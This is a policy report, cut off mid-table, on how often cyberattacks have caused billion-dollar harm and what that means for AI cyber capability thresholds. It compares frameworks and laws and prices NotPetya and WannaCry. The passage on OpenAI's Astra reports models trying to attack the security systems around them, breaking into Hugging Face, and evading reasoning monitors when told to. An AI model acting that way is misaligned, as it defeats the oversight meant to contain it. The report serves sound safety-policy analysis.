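# How often cyberattacks cause catastrophic harm, and what that implies for AI capability thresholds

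## What a base rate is and why a capability threshold needs one

Cyberattacks are attempts to steal from, disrupt or damage computer systems and the things that depend on them. Most harm a single victim, and the loss is small relative to a national economy. A few have spread across the world and cost a billion dollars or more each. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage from NotPetya, self-spreading malware released in 2017, at about $10 billion.

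Several companies that build the most capable AI models expect that these models could make large cyberattacks more frequent, or enable people to carry them out who cannot do so today. To prepare for this, the companies have written policies that set a level of hacking ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Whether that level is right depends partly on how often cyberattacks have caused catastrophic harm so far.

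### How a frontier safety framework works

Such a policy is usually called a frontier safety framework. The first ones appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. By mid-2025 more than a dozen companies had one, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body.

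A framework works by if-then rules. The developer picks a capability that could enable extreme harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting who can use it, or better protecting its files from theft. The developer must then judge whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to release or train further.

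Capability tests measure performance on tasks. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, found that people with AI help did not do significantly better on a set of hacking exercises than people without it. They later gave the same exercises to AI agents running on two of Anthropic's models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the agents solved each exercise in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. This is a striking change in what a novice can do, but it does not by itself show how many attacks will happen each year or how much money will be lost. Halstead and Righetti argue that without a model of how harm occurs, nobody can tell whether a weak test result means a system is safe or a strong one means it is too dangerous.

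### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which additional safety measures become necessary. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. In United States aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for cyberattacks might set a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the chance that criminals will use an AI system to cause a stated amount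 of economic damage.

Developers rely on capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities far more easily than they can estimate its risk. Koessler and colleagues accept that reason, but they want developers to calculate the threshold. A company would first decide how much risk is too much. It would then build a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk passes the limit.

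Companies have mostly left out the earlier steps. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies looked mainly at whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and much less at how likely it was to do so. This focus has persisted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance as a quantified severity times a quantified probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) defines the industry's cyber thresholds as performance levels at which new or more scalable hazards become "feasible", which also describes possibility rather than likelihood. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that such thresholds often neglect who the attackers are and what they want, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

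Anyone who sets a capability threshold therefore implicitly sets a risk threshold too. They assume that risk is tolerable below the capability threshold and intolerable above it unless safeguards are in place. That assumption can be wrong. Koessler and colleagues stress that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or defenders may improve. A threshold can also be too loose if a modest ability multiplies an already large number of attacks.

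The arithmetic shows where history enters. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as a product:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack*

A capability test bears mainly on the probability of success. The starting value of that probability and the other two quantities have to come from other sources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI before it estimates uplift, the increase in what an attacker can do because of access to a model. Without that first estimate, the same test result could correspond to very different amounts of added harm. If a new model triples the harm from a kind of attack that has been costing $100 million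 a year, it adds $200 million a year. If the attack has been costing $10 billion a year, the model adds $20 billion.

A serious objection to this approach is that the numbers are poor. Koessler and colleagues concede that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable and that a numerical limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. The Frontier Model Forum observes that nuclear engineers can often use historical failure rates of components, whereas AI developers' estimates are mostly qualitative or based on consulting experts. Cyberattacks are a partial exception because past attacks can be counted, even if badly.

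### Base rate, severity and tail

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of something that can happen, how likely it is, and what its consequences would be. The terms below are used to describe these three parts.

The *base rate* is how often events of a given kind and size have happened per year, before any assumptions about AI. It helps to use a rate from the years before capable AI because developers don't share a baseline. Some compare a new model with the tools already available, including other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this allows "risk creep", in which many models may each add a little risk, none of them enough to cross a threshold, while the total keeps growing. A rate from before capable AI doesn't change as new models are released, though conditions may have changed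 since then.

*Severity* is the harm done by one event. It can be measured in money, deaths or injuries, or the number of people who lost a service and for how long. The *exceedance rate* is the expected number of events per year at or above a given severity. Insurers use a related measure, the probability of at least one such loss in a year, and often quote its inverse, the return period. Verisk, which models catastrophes for insurers, explains that a 50-year return period means one occurrence every 50 years on average. Two such events can still happen in successive years.

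*Expected annual loss* is the yearly frequency of each possible event times its severity, summed over all events. Verisk and the insurance trade call this average annual loss. The *tail* is the far end of the severity distribution, which contains the very large, very rare events.

### Two risks with the same average

Take two imaginary kinds of attack. One causes $10 billion of damage and happens once every 10 years on average. The other causes $100 billion and happens once every 100 years. Each has an expected annual loss of $1 billion:

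*$10 billion × 0.1 per year = $1 billion per year*

*$100 billion × 0.01 per year = $1 billion per year*

If both kinds of event exist, the exceedance rate is 0.01 per year at $100 billion and 0.11 per year at $10 billion, because the rate at $10 billion includes the larger events.

Now suppose that the record covers 30 years and that events arrive independently at a constant rate. An observer would expect about three of the $10 billion events, and the chance of seeing none is only about 5%, so an empty record would be good reason to doubt the assumed rate. For the $100 billion event, the expected count is 0.3 and the chance of seeing none is about 74%, so an empty record is weak evidence about the rate. Even if $100 billion events came once a decade, ten times as often as assumed, a 30-year record would still contain none about one time in 20. From an empty record alone, an observer could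 not confidently rule out an expected annual loss of almost $10 billion from these events, or one close to zero.

Evidence about $100 billion attacks has to come from the pattern among smaller attacks, from near misses, or from models of how an attack would spread. Waiting would not help either. If AI doubled the frequency of both $10 billion and $100 billion attacks, the $10 billion attacks would come every five years instead of every ten, and a decade might pass before anyone could suspect a change. The $100 billion attacks would come every 50 years instead of every 100, and people would probably not notice the change within a working lifetime.

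The two risks may also call for different policies. A society that suffers a $10 billion attack every decade can learn from each one, and insurers can gain some experience in pricing the risk. With a $100 billion attack once a century, there may be no earlier case to learn from, so safeguards introduced after the first one would be too late. Someone who cares only about the long-run average will treat the two risks as equal, but someone who thinks a single huge loss does more damage than ten smaller ones, because it overwhelms the capacity to recover, will pay more to prevent the $100 billion attack. Regulators in other industries tend not to rely on the average alone. Koessler and colleagues note that, at least for deaths, regulators usually set several limits, each pairing a frequency with a severity, often as a line on a chart that allows larger accidents only at lower frequencies.

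### Kinds of harm

Attacks also differ in what they do, and a base rate for one kind of harm is a poor guide to another.

Theft takes money, personal data or secrets. Stolen money is fairly easy to value, but stolen secrets are not. The 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, for example, exposed security-clearance data on millions of Americans, and the main harm was geopolitical. Disruption stops systems from working or makes their data unusable, as NotPetya did, and the losses come from interrupted business and repairs. Physical damage occurs when an attack reaches machinery, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, and it may be best measured in deaths or injuries. Systemic failure can begin with any of these. It spreads through something that many organisations share, such as a payment network, a cloud provider or a power grid, until the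 total loss far exceeds the harm at the point of attack. The Frontier Model Forum mentions one example, a cyberattack that causes a financial market crash.

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to building worms that destroy data on many machines is one narrow skill, developing very powerful exploits. Espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of skills. A model that passes a test of exploit development may therefore raise the risk of disruption considerably but the risk of physical damage less.

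### Who can attack

The number of people able to carry out an attack is another part of the base rate. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced a scale of five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, which grades operations by the resources behind them. Each level includes the capacities of all the levels below it. The table condenses the definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full. The last column gives Halstead and Righetti's estimates of how many actors can reach each level but no higher. These estimates rest on a small survey and are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

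| Level | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Typical example | Estimated actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group | 100–1,000 |
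| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation of one of the most capable states | About 5 |

The scale is deliberately simplified. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, who have little money but start with access that outsiders lack. The steep fall in the last column matters most here, because if AI let OC2 actors do what only OC4 and OC5 actors can do now, the number of possible attackers would rise from a few dozen to tens of thousands. The table contains no evidence on how many of them would want to attack.

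### Three marks, and the order of the check

This report uses three levels of damage from a single event, $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, to compare thresholds with the record. California's and New York's AI laws use $1 billion in damage, alongside a threshold for deaths and serious injuries, to define catastrophic risk. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, the low end of the "tens of billions of dollars" in economic damage that frameworks address, according to the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's framework covers capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage, and Halstead and Righetti think worse versions of past worms could plausibly have reached that order of magnitude.

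All three marks apply to single events, not yearly totals. Confusing the two can make it look as if the world crossed a threshold long ago. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes spending on defence and combines many separate losses, so it doesn't show how often a single event causes $1 billion or more in losses.

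Checking a capability threshold against the record means taking the harm first, the history second and AI only after that, so that hopes or fears about a new model do not colour the starting point:

1. Read what harm the framework or law names, and in what unit.
2. Count the past attacks that reached that level, and price them.
3. Estimate the tail, where there are too few events to count.
4. Compare the result with what insurers have paid and with the disasters they plan for.
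5. Examine physical damage separately, including what states were able to do but held back from.
6. Correct for what the record misses and for ways in which the future may differ from it.
7. Model what AI adds, for computer worms and then for everyday crime and organised attacks.
8. Choose the level of harm that the threshold should guard against.

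## What harm the frameworks and laws name

The laws and company policies on AI models' hacking ability name very different amounts of harm. California's law starts at $1 billion in damage from one incident, while OpenAI's policy starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Several developers name no amount, and none of the documents puts a number on how likely the harm has to be. Developers revise these policies often, so each wording below is given with its date.

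### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to "hundreds of billions of dollars". The company says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures also cover lesser harms.

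Taken literally, "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, about 20 times the damage from NotPetya. The definition leaves open whether a single attack must cause all of that damage. If yearly totals counted, the estimate that Anterola and colleagues use for all cybercrime, $500 billion a year, would already exceed the threshold. The single-event reading fits the rest of the document better, because OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be felt at once or could not be remedied, and a year of ordinary fraud does not match that description well.

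This is one of five criteria that a capability must meet before OpenAI tracks it. The others are that the harm is plausible, that tests can measure the capability, that the harm is severe in the sense above, and that it is "net new". Plausible means that someone can trace a causal path from the capability to the harm. None of the five criteria concerns how often such harm has occurred or would occur.

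OpenAI argues that where a risk is new, a developer may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. This is a fair reason not to demand a precedent before acting, but OpenAI's test of newness still depends on the past. A harm is net new if it could not have been caused at that scale, by that kind of attacker or at that cost with the tools of about 2021. Applying the test requires knowing what attackers were achieving in 2021 and what it cost them.

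### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches one of them, High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with decent defences, or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

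A model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways:

- With suitable tools but no human help, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a way of using a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can work out and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

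OpenAI describes the danger at its High level as a larger volume of the attacks that already occur, so the harm from past attacks is a natural baseline. It describes Critical capabilities as bringing a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", for which the historical record can offer only partial comparisons. The best-resourced states can already break into hardened systems with large teams, so much of the novelty would be that such attacks would take fewer resources and more people could carry them out.

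OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for this. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model passes, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

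OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer and finds that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. These conditions limit but do not rule out the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

### The same levels under a $1 billion definition

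In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with AI laws. It covers much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework: risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

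The newer document sorts cyber capability into three tiers. Tier 1 covers help available from public sources and some technical assistance using known methods. Tier 2 closely follows the High level and adds that the help goes to small organisations. Tier 3 repeats the Critical level almost word for word.

So OpenAI uses nearly the same capability descriptions to guard against a $1 billion incident and against harm at least 200 times larger. If the company had calculated its capability thresholds from a harm it wanted to prevent, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, a change of that size should have changed the thresholds. OpenAI could answer that Tier 2 guards against the smaller harm and Tier 3 against the larger one, but neither document assigns an amount of damage to a tier, so readers cannot check this.

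OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, and that risk estimates inform the tiers. It publishes no figures, so nobody outside the company can compare the estimates with past losses.

### The laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI's paraphrase of the law leaves out serious injuries.

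In another respect, the law is narrower than its dollar figure suggests, because the incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct by the model. For cyberattacks, the model must act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. On a plain reading, that clause would not cover a billion-dollar attack by criminals who used a model to write their malware but directed the operation themselves. People directed all the large attacks before capable AI, so those attacks are easy to compare with the law's dollar figure but not with its description of the attacker. What counts as property is also open to argument. Much of the loss from an attack such as NotPetya comes from interrupted business, and a narrow reading of "damage to, or loss of, property" might exclude some of it.

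New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and uses the same $1 billion mark, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

The European Union's rules give no dollar or euro figure for harm. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which covers large effects on public health, safety, security or society as a whole. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet those duties. It describes cyber risk as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, that a model might enable by lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing the impact they can achieve. The wording in OpenAI's governance document comes from this description. The Code asks developers to define risk tiers by what models can do. Developers may add estimates of risk, but they can comply without stating how much harm they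 are trying to prevent.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework comes closest to a risk threshold. Its cyber level applies to a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Applying this wording properly would require estimating how many attacks occur and how much harm they cause, but the framework gives no figure for "severe".

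Meta built its February 2025 framework around outcomes it wanted to prevent, including an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software, and widespread economic damage through large-scale scams. A model counted as Critical if it would uniquely enable one of these. The outcomes differ greatly in scale. A break-in at one company might cost millions of dollars, while a flaw in popular software could lead to losses at thousands of companies at once.

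xAI, in its framework of August 2025, named amounts close to California's: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The number that it tested was a different one. It wanted its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests that its policy restricts. A refusal rate indicates how well a safeguard works, but it cannot reveal whether the chance of a $1 billion attack is high or low.

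Microsoft's February 2025 framework described a capability to significantly help someone carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, but did not specify an amount of harm. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, had no cyber threshold. California's law still requires Anthropic to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, so the law's $1 billion definition applies to the company.

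| Document | Harm it names | Unit | Probability | One event or yearly total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions in damage | People; dollars of economic damage | None | Not stated | Capability levels, with a separate definition of harm |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses | People; dollars of property damage or losses | None published | One event | Capability tiers, with a separate definition of harm |
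| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harm on a "severe" scale | None | None, though it refers to expected harm | Not stated | Capability, defined by added harm |
| Meta, February 2025 | Listed outcomes, from a corporate break-in to widespread fraud | None | None | Not stated | Outcome |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | People; dollars | "Non-trivial" | One event | Refusal rate, with a separate definition of harm |
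| Microsoft, February 2025 | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | None | None | Not stated | Capability |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold | – | – | – | – |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than $1 billion in damage, or a set number of deaths and serious injuries | People; dollars of property damage or loss | "Foreseeable and material" in SB 53 | One event | Outcome |
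| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | None | None | Not stated | Capability tiers |

### How OpenAI judged that Astra was Critical

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but a model reached that level first. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

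OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes the evidence, which came from automated tests, expert-supervised attacks on real software, and an outside laboratory.

Astra did much better on the automated tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, but some of the tests were nearly useless for measuring how capable Astra was. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI cautioned that the score might be too high because the model may have seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than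 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate test on software similar to OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one.

The supervised attacks are more relevant to the Critical wording. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts could step in for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then found that this browser version lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

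Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, obtained more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and discovered new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It solved nine of ten longer attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and OpenAI relays Irregular's finding that no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded.

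The threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". One browser and one operating system are not many, but they are among the most carefully defended programs in wide use, and a model that can break them will probably find weaker systems easier. Irregular's results suggest that Astra was still some way from defeating the best defences reliably. The designation seems reasonable, if cautious, though "many" and "hardened" are imprecise enough to allow a different judgement. OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

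The tests could not establish how much damage would follow. OpenAI considers specific harms only in its planning of safeguards, which covers three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that could spread by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". For each, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attacker needs. Only the financial scenario includes an amount. A multibillion-dollar loss would easily exceed California's threshold but could still fall far short of OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

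### The safeguards and the halt rule

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful, unauthorised actions. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more requests, added classifiers to detect abuse, applied stricter limits to accounts that looked risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

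OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work, to guard against unauthorised actions. Testers also gave each model very hard hacking tasks to see whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to try.

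All these figures measure how the model and its safeguards behave in tests. What they imply about severe harm depends on who tries to misuse the model. A 91.5% refusal rate could be enough against a few casual attackers but inadequate against a patient group that can try thousands of times, so OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone.

The framework's halt rule was harder to apply than it looked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models meant for release. The pause followed a test in which some of the company's models, not including Astra, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and stopped Astra work that did not meet new security controls. Smaller-scale training continued, and the company restarted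 the large run on 28 August.

This was a partial halt. Whether it satisfied the rule depends on when OpenAI can be said to have specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which the April 2025 text had not yet defined. OpenAI in effect wrote the standard while deciding whether a model met it. That may have been unavoidable for the first such model, but it means the outcome depended more on the company's judgement than on its written policy.

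### How far the rewrite has gone

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together and better reflect the abilities of future models. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security during training, but did not mention the definition of severe harm.

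OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. The company offered some initial guidelines and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

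OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, models must now pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI had also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they needed more time to meet its standards.

These are real changes in practice, but OpenAI appears not to have published a third version of the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still assesses cyber ability against the Critical level, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* reports that both GPT-6.2 models received that rating. So within three months, Critical has become the normal rating for OpenAI's new leading models. Since the framework has no higher cyber level, a model that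 barely qualifies gets the same rating as one that is much more dangerous.

### What the wording ties to the record

Only OpenAI's definition of severe harm clearly describes a tail event. It starts at $200 billion in damage, well above what NotPetya caused, so counting past attacks cannot directly show how often such harm occurs.

California, New York and xAI name $1 billion, and so does OpenAI when it describes its legal duties. NotPetya alone shows that attacks of this size happen, and people can count them to estimate a base rate. But California's clause on cyberattacks covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight. The "tens of billions" that the Frontier Model Forum finds in frameworks falls between $1 billion and the higher amount, and there may be a few attacks of that size.

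Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the size of the harm but doesn't specify a size. Meta's list includes some events that could be modest and others that could be enormous. Microsoft's threshold, the EU Code's tiers and OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model or its user can do. A developer can find that a model has reached one of these levels, as OpenAI did with Astra, without estimating the expected damage.

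None of these thresholds is based on published loss data. California's law gives no reason for setting its threshold for catastrophe at $1 billion, and OpenAI's only stated reason for choosing hundreds of billions is that it wanted a high bar. The choice matters a lot in practice because, if billion-dollar attacks already happen every few years, a model that doubled their number would add one catastrophe by California's definition every few years. Severe harm by OpenAI's definition might still be very unlikely in any given decade.

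## Counting and pricing the costliest attacks since 1998

To find out whether billion-dollar attacks already happen every few years, we have to list past attacks and estimate what each one cost. Attacks of that size usually make the news, so listing them is fairly easy. Estimating their cost is much harder, because the victims are in many countries, most of them never publish their losses, and some of the harm falls on companies whose own computers kept working. NotPetya is the best place to start, because economists have estimated its cost with a method that outsiders can check.

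### The price of NotPetya

Russian military intelligence released NotPetya in June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian organisations. The malware entered through tax software that most companies in Ukraine used, and it spread from Ukrainian subsidiaries into the global networks of several multinationals. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, estimated the cost in two steps.

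They began with the companies that the malware hit directly. They used company filings and several thousand news articles to identify eight listed firms outside Ukraine and Russia that had reported losses. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million, the delivery company FedEx $400 million and the shipping line Maersk $300 million. The other five were Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance, Beiersdorf and WPP, and the total for all eight was $1.8 billion. These sums include lost sales as well as repairs. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

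They then estimated the harm to those firms' customers. They found 233 customers in a database of trading relationships and compared their profits before and after the attack with those of firms of similar size, in the same industry and country, that did not buy from any of the eight. Suppose two American makers of medical equipment are about the same size, and one ships its goods with Maersk while the other uses a carrier that escaped the malware. If their profits moved together until 2017 and the Maersk customer's profits then fell behind, the gap is an estimate of the attack's cost to that customer.

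The customers' operating profit as a share of their assets fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of a typical firm's profitability. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that this cost the customers $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses, and call that estimate conservative. They found no significant effect on the eight firms' suppliers or on their customers' own customers. The direct losses and the customers' losses add up to $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars.

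Most of that total comes from the statistical comparison, which is imprecise. The standard error on the 1.3-point fall is 0.6 points, so the data are compatible with a true fall of about 0.1 to 2.5 points. The $7.3 billion figure is similarly uncertain.

Halstead and Righetti, of the research centre GovAI, point out biases in both directions. The estimate may be too high because it can count sales that moved to other firms. If a Maersk customer lost orders to a rival, the world lost less than the customer did, and if that rival is in the comparison group, its gain widens the measured gap. Some sales were also only delayed. The skin-care company Beiersdorf reported that €35 million of sales had slipped into the next quarter. The estimate may be too low because it leaves out governments, hospitals, private companies and every firm in Ukraine, where about 75% of the infections occurred. With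 a rough allowance for Ukraine and its lower incomes, Halstead and Righetti get about $17 billion.

They also tried a cruder method. Ukraine's finance minister said that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, or about $560 million. Divided among roughly 500,000 infected machines, that is about $1,100 each. They then scaled the cost per machine to incomes in other countries, so that a German infection counts 17 times as much as a Ukrainian one, and added up the countries' costs to get a total of only $2.6 billion. This total depends heavily on the minister's figure, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police dismissed such figures at the time as "rather arbitrary calculations".

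Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the economists' study and estimate NotPetya's damage to be on the order of $10 billion. The US government's figure, which came from former White House adviser Tom Bossert, is also $10 billion, but nobody has published the calculation behind it. NotPetya therefore almost certainly cost more than $1 billion, but it could easily have cost less than $10 billion.

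### The price of WannaCry

WannaCry, another piece of self-spreading malware, had struck the month before. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of its worldwide cost, so they made two of their own.

The higher estimate applies NotPetya's cost per infected machine, which they put at about $17,000, to WannaCry. WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines, so the total would be about $4 billion. They treat this as an upper bound because NotPetya wiped whole disks, while WannaCry damaged less of each machine and some victims recovered their files.

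The lower estimate starts from the English National Health Service (NHS), one of the best-known victims. Researchers had put the cost to its hospitals at about £6 million. Scaling that up to the whole health service and then to the world gives around $1 billion, though Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in those steps. Their doubts are justified, because the British health department put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. If the rest of the world economy suffered in proportion to the NHS, the £6 million figure would imply a global cost of $4.4 billion, and the £92 million figure would imply $68 billion.

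Most articles repeat a figure of $4 billion from the risk-modelling firm Cyence. Others attribute a figure of $8 billion to the same firm, and Halstead and Righetti could not find the original source of either. Their own range of $1 billion to $4 billion is reasonable, but at the low end the attack only just counts as a billion-dollar event.

### Johansmeyer's catalogue

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) has a much longer list, covering 24 events between 1998 and 2024. Tom Johansmeyer, a University of Kent researcher who also works in reinsurance (the business of insuring insurers), searched the internet for large cyber events and any public estimates of their cost. He found 93 estimates from 20 sources for these events.

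To qualify as a cyber catastrophe, an event must have caused at least $800 million in economic loss, in 2025 dollars, and affected a significant number of victims. The threshold was set at $800 million instead of $1 billion because the lower figure brought in two more events. The word "catastrophe" comes from insurance, where it means a widespread loss, though not necessarily a devastating one, so large losses with a single victim are left out.

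When he found only one estimate, he used it. When several estimates roughly agreed, he stayed close to their average unless one source was clearly more credible. When they diverged, he chose the source he trusted most. He acknowledges how much judgement this took. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, his only source gave a range from $250 million to "Several Billion", so he picked $1 billion and called the choice "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

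Ten of his events cost $10 billion or more in 2025 dollars:

| Event | Year | Cost in 2025 dollars | Published estimates, in dollars of the time | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $73 billion | $30–37.1 billion | 5 |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $72.8 billion | $4–38.5 billion | 8 |
| Klez | 2001 | $39.6 billion | $9–19.8 billion | 4 |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $32.3 billion | $7.7–15 billion | 9 |
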